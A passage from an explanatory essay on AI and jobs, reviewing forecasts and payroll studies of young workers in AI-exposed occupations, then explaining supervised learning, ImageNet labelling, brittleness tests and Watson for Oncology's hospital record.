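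The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists in the American Medicare system in 2023 and projected that the number would grow by a quarter by 2055, even without extra training places. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American training programmes had increased their places to a record 1,208 that year. Average pay had reached $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 10% more after inflation. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that makes heavy use of AI, employed 55% more radiologists than at the time of Hinton's remark.

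Hinton's advice about how many people hospitals would need does not follow from his claim about what programs would be able to do, even if one ignores how unevenly such programs perform in hospitals. Besides interpreting images, radiologists decide which scan a patient should have, discuss results with other doctors, carry out procedures and teach. Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found, in a study published in 2013, that they spent only about 36% of their working time interpreting images. If software took over all of that, the remaining 64% would still need doing. Assuming that this work grows with the number of patients, a hospital would need its full staff again once it had 56% more patients (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Demand for scans has grown for years, partly because populations are ageing and partly because doctors order more scans when scanning is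 faster.

Most approved programs have also detected only one or a few conditions each, so a department would need dozens of them to cover what a radiologist checks in a morning. Someone has to take legal responsibility for the radiology report, too.

In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. This is a fair correction of his technical claim, which better programs may yet prove right, but it does little to defend his advice to stop training radiologists. A medical student who followed that advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay, and a country that followed it would have had a worse shortage. Radiologists are unusually well protected, however, by licensing, growing demand and the variety of their work. Conversable Economist's *Technology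 and job categories in decline* (2022) mentions them alongside tax preparers, warehouse workers and retail clerks, few of whom have all of those advantages.

### Forecasts about generative AI

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unlike Frey and Osborne, he forecast actual losses, by May 2030 at the latest. Because he said "could", the forecast would not be strictly false if the losses didn't happen, but anyone can check the figures and the date.

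Other industry leaders disagree with him. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". The investor Marc Andreessen said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected more job displacement by now than has occurred. All of these people profit from AI, so commercial interest alone can't explain their disagreement about mass unemployment.

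In September 2026, Anthropic set out three scenarios for disruption to the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported them under a headline that gave a four-year timeframe. A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, not necessarily what anyone expects, but readers could easily mistake the one-in-five figure for a forecast, as they had with the 47%.

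### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that employment has changed comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, mainly using GPT-4's ratings of the tasks in O\*NET, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

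Across all ages, employment in these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job loss. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If their employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the rest, its index would be 110 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

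Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, the latter in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Those figures are not directly comparable with the 19% reported in 2026, because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the simpler measure used in 2026, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a slower increase than the headline figures suggest.

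Firms have created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop has been no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. A wave of dismissals would have made departures more common in the exposed occupations. Suppose, for example, that a bank employs 100 junior analysts, 25 at each age from 22 to 25. Every year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the age group, and the bank hires 25 new graduates. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, it will have 95 analysts under 26 after one year and 80 after four, without dismissing anyone.

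Other American data support this account. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations are not losing jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed lower. Their employment there declined by 12% over ten quarters. In California, however, researchers cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

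Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of requests to its model Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but there was no such pattern where they mostly asked for help. This difference is harder to explain by a general slump in office hiring, although requests to one company's model are a rough guide to how employers use AI.

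### Interest rates, remote work and education

ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to isolate because the economy was already changing when it came out. The Federal Reserve had started to raise interest rates in March 2022, technology firms were ending a hiring boom, and many offices had moved to remote work. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming thinks that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work was the cause, since new employees are harder to train at a distance. OPB also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that firms were less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. The analysis found no role for AI in the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

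Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the factor behind each explanation. They used firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows how employment of people aged 22 to 25 changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Difference between occupations that the comparison allows for | Relative change, in percentage points |
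|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Accounting for interest rates makes no difference to the gap, but this test is weaker than it looks. Its measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. A better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening as they stabilised and then fell. Remote work explains a small part of the gap in these data, but Lambert and Schindler found that it explained much more when they used online professional profiles and job advertisements. However, the ADP data show a similar gap in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

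Allowing for education, the most important of the three differences, halves the estimate. Allowing for all three leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, comparing only jobs with similar shares of graduates removes part of the effect being measured. The smaller estimate is better if something else went wrong for young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept both possibilities and treat the two estimates as a range. They also find the gap in occupations where few people have degrees, which suggests that problems specific to graduates don't fully explain it.

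Their own data partly support Deming's point about timing. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then began falling in mid-2020 and was back to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. If the fall had only been a correction of the boom, it should have stopped around there, but it continued for another 17 points. So ChatGPT can't have started the decline, but the end of the boom doesn't explain most of it.

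The sample is a more serious weakness. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the typical American firm and have more exposed jobs. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2-point estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The change may therefore have been much smaller nationwide than at these firms, at least until 2024.

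### Graduates and the choice of comparison group

Fairlie and Wu found no sign that AI had raised the unemployment rate of recent graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They concentrated on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They expected summer 2026 to be the first in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

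Unemployment in those months was not unusually high compared with the four previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then included people who said they wanted a job but had not recently looked for one. This raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Across occupations, they found some evidence of a link between unemployment and the possibility of remote work, which fits Deming's explanation.

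This finding is compatible with the payroll study because the two measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, while the payroll records contain one fewer analyst. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a study by Census Bureau researchers, provides good evidence that this happens. It linked graduation records to later employment and earnings in any kind of job. In the majors most exposed to AI, new graduates' employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them worked in shops, restaurants and hotels. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that earnings in the most exposed majors had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, and that the Census study cannot show how much of the damage AI caused. The effects also shrank as graduates moved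 to better jobs, although they did not disappear within the period studied.

The base years also matter, because three of the four earlier summers that Fairlie and Wu compared with 2026 came after ChatGPT's release. If hiring had declined a little each year since then, the summers of 2023 to 2025 would already include part of the decline, and 2026 would not stand out. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports a gradual rise in unemployment that is compatible with this, with the rate for new graduates up 1.6 points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026. Fairlie and Wu were testing for a jump in 2026, and they give good evidence that there was no large one.

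*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), instead compares young people with and without degrees. Unemployment has risen over three years for those without degrees too, and they are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so EPI considers AI an unlikely cause. In a companion article, EPI blames much of the problem on a low rate of hiring throughout the economy, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. This is a sensible explanation of the general weakness, but it explains the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs less well. The comparison also works only if AI does not affect young people without degrees. They too work as clerks and customer service agents, and some of them now compete with graduates for jobs in shops.

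### The whole workforce and office jobs

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies people of all ages, not just the young. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations had not clearly changed with the arrival of AI either.

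The Yale result is compatible with a real effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 index points among these exposed young workers amounts to about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Yale result is stronger evidence against the claim that AI has already displaced workers of all ages, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not make.

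*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, with the organisation RAISE US, gave a larger estimate of missing jobs. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs never existed, and their number depends entirely on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The fall also started only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

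Productivity figures might help to show whether job losses come from AI or weak demand. If customers were buying less, firms would cut staff and output together. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, describes a calculation by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian for information, professional services and finance, the three sectors that use AI most. Their trend productivity growth has been 5.0% since 2022, compared with 2.2% before. This fits the idea that AI lets firms do the same work with fewer people. But productivity also rises when firms shed employees they didn't need, and many firms had hired too many people in 2021.

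AI adoption may make older workers more valuable. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied companies in 41 countries, using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records. They compared foreign branches of companies that had adopted generative AI with similar branches of other companies. The share of junior staff fell in the adopting companies' branches, mostly because the number of senior staff grew. Total employment seems to have risen modestly. A study that reports only the junior share can therefore suggest a loss of entry-level jobs when few have gone. Chandar is also one of the three researchers who found the shortfall in the ADP data, where the number of young people in exposed jobs did fall.

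### What would count as proof

The sceptics have been fairly clear about what would change their minds. The Yale researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, an article about an earlier edition of their analysis, that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk. They would presumably accept a lasting shift away from those occupations across the whole workforce as evidence. By the time the data met that high standard, a generation of graduates might already have had trouble starting their careers. Fairlie and Wu's method requires less, since a significant rise in young graduates' unemployment, relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees, would count in favour of an effect. To convince Deming, the decline would have to follow the adoption of AI more closely than it follows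 the spread of remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a promising way to find the cause. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A growing firm may buy it and hire people for the same reason, and a struggling one may buy it to cut costs. Chandar and Klein Teeselink tried to get around this by studying foreign branches, where the decision to adopt may depend less on local business conditions.

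Another test is whether the shortfall moves into the 26-to-30 age group as the smaller cohorts grow older. It should if firms have permanently reduced junior hiring, as in the example of the bank, but it should fade if graduates are starting late and then catching up. So far the estimates for people aged 26 to 30 are small, between 5 and 7 points depending on the sample. If the gap among the youngest closed while firms increased their use of AI, that would be strong evidence against AI as the cause.

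For Amodei's forecast to come true, entry-level employment would have to fall far more than any of these studies has found. If the shortfall in the ADP data kept growing at the pace of the year to June 2026, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, and part of that would be jobs never added rather than jobs lost. Half of all entry-level office jobs would disappear by then only if the decline sped up considerably. It might, since the models are improving quickly and firms are still learning to use them, but the employment data up to 2026 show no such acceleration.

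## Why supervised learning needs labelled data and produces narrow systems

The job forecasts of the 2010s covered whole occupations, but most of the AI systems that firms were using at the time handled a single step of somebody's work. Engineers had usually built these systems by supervised learning. Sceptics such as Dubhashi and Lappin cited the systems' narrowness and need for labelled data as evidence against the talk of superintelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on why the systems were narrow, and a spam filter is simple enough to show the reason.

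### Building a spam filter

The engineer starts with messages that people have labelled as junk or not junk, and describes each one in numbers. A real filter uses thousands of them, but two are enough here: whether the message contains the word "free" and whether the sender is in the user's address book, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The filter multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds the results:

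output = w₁ × free + w₂ × known sender

The label is 1 for junk and 0 for anything else, and any output above 0.5 counts as junk.

Next the engineer chooses a loss, which measures how far an output is from its label. Squaring the difference is a common choice. For n messages, the average loss is

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where x is a message, f(x) is the filter's output and y is the label. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, describe supervised learning as the search for an f that makes this average small. The formula also shows why the method needs labels. Without y there is no loss to reduce.

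Training then adjusts the weights. It takes one example at a time and changes each weight by the rule

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the weight rises. Suppose that there are three messages, that both weights start at 0.5 and that the first step uses message B. The output for B is 1.0 and its label is 0, so the slope is 2 × (1.0 − 0) = 2 for both weights. With a step size of 0.1, each weight falls by 0.2, to 0.3.

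| Message | "Free" | Known sender | Label | Output at the start | Output after one step | Output after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Average loss | | | | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The first step improved the outputs for B and C but made the output for A worse, because A also contains "free". Improving the output for one example can worsen the output for another, so training goes through the examples repeatedly. Here it ends with weights close to 0.67 and −0.33, which sort all three messages correctly.

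A low loss on the training messages does not show that the filter will work on new ones, since a filter with many weights could memorise the training messages. The engineer therefore tests it on labelled messages kept out of training. If the filter gets 30 out of 1,000 of these wrong, its measured error rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, allowing for chance.

### What the filter can answer, and where its error rate applies

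The finished filter gives each message one of two answers. It can't mark a message as urgent, or as coming from the user's landlord, because neither answer was among the labels. A larger set of labels has the same limit. Among the thousand categories in the 2012 ImageNet contest, Hardt and Recht count 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A network trained on these categories could not answer "nurse", even if the photograph clearly showed one.

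To add a category for nurses, somebody had to collect and label photographs of nurses and train the network again. Engineers often started from a network trained on ImageNet and reused the visual features it had learned, even when the new task had quite different labels. These features were therefore useful beyond the labels the network could originally give, but each new use still required new labels and more training.

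The 3% error rate holds only if later messages come from the same source as the test messages. Suppose spammers start writing "fr3e", these messages make up a tenth of the mail, and the filter gets half of them wrong. The overall error rate rises to 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%. The original test could not have revealed this because it used only old mail. Such a change is called distribution shift. A system may still work after a shift, but the theory of supervised learning no longer gives any assurance that it will.

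Even a slight change in the test data can lower a model's score. Researchers collected new test pictures for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran many published models on them. According to Hardt and Recht, every model scored substantially lower than on the old pictures. But the models that had done best on the old test also did best on the new one. The contest had therefore measured real progress, although its scores overstated how well a model would do on other data.

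### How ImageNet got its labels

Fei-Fei Li, later a professor at Stanford, began planning ImageNet in 2006. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that she wanted pictures for every English noun, against the conventional wisdom. Her group took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each category.

Search engines return many wrong pictures, so people had to check them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group paid workers to do this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and picked out those that showed the object. For every category, at least ten people voted on a first sample of pictures, and a program used their votes to calculate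 how much agreement the remaining pictures needed. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five votes, and one of an ordinary cat far fewer.

By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries had labelled them, an average of about 290 accepted pictures each, not counting repeated votes and rejected candidates. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures from the ImageNet contest and found only five labelling errors, but each picture had just one official label, even if it showed several things.

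The contest used a small part of this collection, and the best programs improved only slightly in its first two years. Alex Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting and retraining a network on a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. The network had about sixty million weights, compared with two in the spam filter. Hsu attributes its success to neural networks, graphics processors and a very large labelled collection, and thinks each needed the others. A similar network from a Swiss laboratory, also trained on graphics processors, had won four image contests in 2011, but those contests used much smaller collections, and most computer vision specialists kept working as before. This suggests ImageNet mattered partly because it made the result hard to dismiss.

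ImageNet also led to an early claim of superhuman performance. In 2015 researchers announced that their model was the first to beat the human error rate, which they took to be 5.1%. Hardt and Recht point out that this figure came from one person, who had practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500. A second person, with less practice, got 12% wrong. A more careful study later found that models did not match the best human labeller until 2020. On the 590 object categories, that person had an error rate below 1%, which no model equalled. The networks' advantage came partly from telling apart dog breeds that most people have never learned.

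### The labelling workforce

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) analysed records of 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The records came from a browser extension that the workers had installed to see their effective hourly pay. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum wage.

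The average employer on the site paid over $11 an hour, but employers who paid little posted far more of the work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks, doing work that employers rejected, and starting tasks they never submitted. Leaving this time out raises the median wage to $3.18 an hour.

These figures cover the whole marketplace, including transcription and other tasks, so they are not exactly the wage for labelling pictures. They also date from some years after ImageNet's main labelling was finished, and workers who install a tool to track their pay may earn more or less than others. Still, those workers would have to be very unusual for the typical wage on the site to be near the legal minimum, and tagging and classifying images were among the most common kinds of work there.

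The price of labels helps to explain which systems firms could build. If three people each take two seconds to check a photograph, a hundred thousand photographs require 167 hours of work, which cost $333 at $2 an hour. If a radiologist paid $250 an hour, roughly the American average, takes two minutes to label a scan, a hundred thousand scans cost $833,000. Labels cost far more when only a specialist can provide them, although automating specialists' work would save the most per hour.

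Some labels cost nothing. An advertising system that predicts whether a user will click gets the right answer a moment later, when the user clicks or doesn't. People still label this data, but they are users who don't know they are doing it.

### Ng's 99% and the one-second rule

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Andrew Ng (2016) told business readers that the types of AI in use were "extremely limited". Ng had started Google's deep-learning team and then ran AI at the Chinese search company Baidu. He wrote that almost all recent progress came from supervised learning, in which software takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. Its main weakness, he wrote, was that it needed so much data. A program that tags people in photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours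 of audio with transcripts.

In a later interview, CXOTalk's *Enterprise AI Strategy*, Ng said that 99% of the recent economic value of AI came from supervised learning. He gave no source or calculation, and in June 2019 he had told WIPO Magazine, published by the UN's intellectual property agency, only that it drove "much of" the value. The 99% is best read as an experienced person's way of saying "nearly all". His impression deserves some weight because he had worked inside the large internet companies, which were making most of the money. He knew less about other industries, where by his own account firms were still working out how to use AI.

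The 99% also refers to money, not the number of systems. If ten advertising systems built by supervised learning earned $99 billion a year, and a thousand systems of other kinds earned $1 billion between them, supervised learning would account for 99% of the value but about 1% of the systems. Ng thought online advertising was probably the most lucrative use. We therefore can't infer from his estimate what share of deployed AI consisted of supervised learning, although his 2016 article suggests he thought this share was high too.

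Ng did not expect these limits to last forever. In 2016 he wrote that a breakthrough might well make "higher levels of intelligence possible", though there was no clear path to one yet. In 2019 he said that learning without labelled data would be very important.

His best-known rule was less cautious. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, "we can probably automate it using AI either now or in ...". His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. In a 2017 talk, *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, he extended the rule to "anything" a person can do in that time.

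The rule works fairly well for tasks such as checking a phone for scratches, where the same judgement recurs thousands of times and labels are cheap. It is a poor general rule because the time a person needs for a task is a weak indicator of the knowledge involved. People understand most sentences they hear in under a second, but they draw on years of experience to do it. The psychologist Gary Marcus made this objection in 2018, and he was right by the standards of the time. The rule is also hard to refute because the phrase "or in the near future" combines what AI could already do with what Ng expected it to do soon.

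### Tests of brittleness

Researchers also tested narrowness by changing a task slightly and checking whether a trained system could still do it. Marcus (2018) collects many of these results in *Deep Learning*. In one, a network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. In others, networks classified lightly defaced stop signs as speed limit signs.

Pictures or objects altered to cause such mistakes are known as adversarial examples. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That may well be enough to change the label, and nobody would notice the difference in the picture. Random changes of the same size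 would mostly cancel out and move the total by only about 0.01. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes. Deep networks are more complicated, but a similar effect is one common explanation of their mistakes.

Adversarial tests measure a network's worst case. A network that errs on every altered picture may err on only 3% of ordinary ones. The worst case matters a great deal for a spam filter, because spammers try to defeat it, and less for a program that sorts holiday photographs. But mistakes on altered pictures are strong evidence that the networks did not recognise objects as people do, since no ordinary viewer would confuse a turtle with a rifle.

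Robin Jia and Percy Liang ran a similar test with text. They took sixteen models trained to answer questions by picking out words in a passage, and added an irrelevant sentence to each passage. After a paragraph about the quarterback John Elway, for example, they added a made-up sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a different game. The models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. They had evidently relied largely on matching words, which had been enough for the original questions.

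Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested game-playing. They trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's Atari player, on *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They then changed the game without letting the program train any further. In one version the paddle sat a few pixels higher, and in another a wall stood in the middle of the screen. They also tried a group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit, and a version with no bricks and three balls to keep in the air. The average scores were as follows:

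| Version of the game | A3C, given the picture | A3C, also given the objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that move when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Kansky and colleagues proposed Schema Networks, a method that learned rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and used them to plan its moves. Those rules still held when the layout changed. A3C had learned which moves to make in particular situations, and many of those moves were wrong once the paddle was higher.

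The comparison is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Kansky and colleagues worked for a company with a rival method. They trained A3C on 200,000 frames, which is less than an hour of play at sixty frames a second and very little for a program of this kind. They don't report its score on the standard game, so it is unclear how much of its weak performance came from the changes to the game and how much from the short training. A3C's scores also varied enormously. Schema Networks received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen, although the second version of A3C had the same information and still did badly. Marcus adds that Schema Networks apparently lacked the Atari player's ability to learn many different games.

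A3C learned by trial and error from the points it scored, without labelled data. So labels can't have been the whole cause of narrowness, and a method that doesn't use them may still produce a system that works only under the conditions it was trained in.

### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus made the sceptical case most fully. He wrote that deep learning was good at "closed-end classification", sorting many possible inputs into a limited set of categories, when it had plenty of data and the test closely resembled the training. He found ten limits outside these conditions. Deep learning needed too much data and transferred poorly to new situations. It had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, and it struggled to infer what a text did not state. It made little use of existing knowledge, did not distinguish causes from correlations, and relied on the world staying stable.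 Its workings were opaque, its answers were often unreliable, and engineers found it hard to build on.

He illustrates the complaint about data by defining a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can immediately say whether they have one. The networks of 2018 could not learn a concept from a definition and needed many examples.

Marcus traced several of the limits to one cause, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network answered 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output had always been 0 during training and the network never learned to switch it on. Adding layers did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks can interpolate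 between their examples but can't extrapolate beyond them.

"Copy the number" and "copy the number but end it in 0" fit the even numbers equally well, so the examples alone could not show the networks which rule was right. People choose the first because it is simpler and because they already know what copying is. The experiment therefore shows that the networks lacked a useful bias toward likely rules. It does not show whether much broader training could give a network such a bias.

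Several researchers who helped build the technology agreed with much of this diagnosis. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop deep learning, said at a large AI conference in December 2019 that "we have machines that learn in a very narrow way", and that they needed much more data than people do and still made stupid mistakes. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* takes these remarks from a report in Wired and treats them as a sign of a coming AI winter, which goes further than Bengio did. It also quotes Facebook's director of AI as saying that larger systems with more data would at some point "hit the wall". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted in the same article, compared the field to "the dog who caught the car", because deep learning had met some old challenges but seemed ill suited to many others. Less than four years later, he argued that the best chatbots were already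 AGI.

This agreement makes the description of the systems more credible, since people rarely understate their own technology. The same people were much less reliable at predicting later systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who had told hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists, said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard way of calculating the slopes in a network of many layers. Marcus reports that the reason was dependence on labelled data. The large language models of the 2020s still used back-propagation, but were trained mostly without labels.

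### From narrow systems to a limit on machine learning

By the end of 2019 there was excellent evidence that the usual systems did one task, needed large amounts of suitable data and often failed when conditions changed. Some sceptics also concluded that machine learning could not lead to general intelligence. Marcus was more moderate. Nine of his ten headings contain "thus far", and he wanted to combine deep learning with other methods, above all programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. But he also wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that AGI would need different kinds of solutions. These claims are about what the method could ever do, which the tests did not measure.

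The fixed set of labels turned out to be a weak reason for that conclusion. The formula for average loss does not limit the number of labels to two or a thousand, and Marcus noted that a network's outputs could stand for words. Suppose a network chooses one of 50,000 words, takes that word as part of its next input and chooses again. After twenty rounds, it could have produced any of about 10⁹⁴ strings. Each choice is closed-end classification, but the resulting string is not restricted to any list that an engineer wrote down.

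People also don't have to supply the labels. Hardt and Recht mention that researchers had found ingenious ways to get labels from unlabelled data. If a program hides the next word of a sentence, that word serves as the label, and training can proceed as it did for the spam filter. Marcus had considered a version in which a network predicts the next frame of a film. He thought it was useful but didn't bring networks any closer to open-ended inference. He was wrong, at least for text. He had given "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" as an example of the kind of question deep learning could do little with, and language models now routinely answer such questions.

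His objection about data unlike the training data is harder to answer because it applies with or without labels. One reply is to make the training data so broad that few new cases fall outside it. For example, a network trained on both odd and even numbers no longer has to extrapolate to copy 15. Broader data can work well when somebody has already recorded most of what a system will encounter. It works less well for rare events and for things that have never happened, and error rates from held-out tests can't show how a system will handle those.

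## How specialised systems performed in hospitals, on the road and in firms

A system that scores well on held-out data may disappoint in a hospital or on a public road for several reasons. Conditions there may differ from those in the training data (distribution shift), internet connections may be slow, and staff may have no time for another warning. The best-known disappointments of the late 2010s came from medicine and driving. Their causes varied considerably, and several of the systems later improved.

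### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company soon promised that Watson would help doctors choose cancer treatments. IBM developed Watson for Oncology with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The system took a patient's details and sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

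Many of the published tests compared Watson for Oncology's choices with those of local doctors, and the results varied widely. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer in India. In one set of Thai cases, agreement ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. A Chinese study in the same list found 96.9% agreement for lung cancer. But when Yao, Wang and colleagues entered the records of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital, they found agreement in only 73.3% of cases (*Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, 2020).

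Agreement with doctors is a weak measure of a program's quality. A program that always agreed with a hospital's doctors would change nobody's treatment there, although it might help a clinic that has no specialists. Disagreement does not show that the program was wrong either, since Thai researchers often traced it to regional guidelines and Chinese researchers mainly to cost. Watson was trained on the preferences of one New York hospital, and these suited some health systems badly.

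The training was a more serious problem. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that IBM had trained the system on invented cases instead of real patients' records, and that internal documents mentioned unsafe recommendations. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business to an investment firm. Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* says the project "ultimately imploded and was sold for parts".

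### Covid scans and distribution shift

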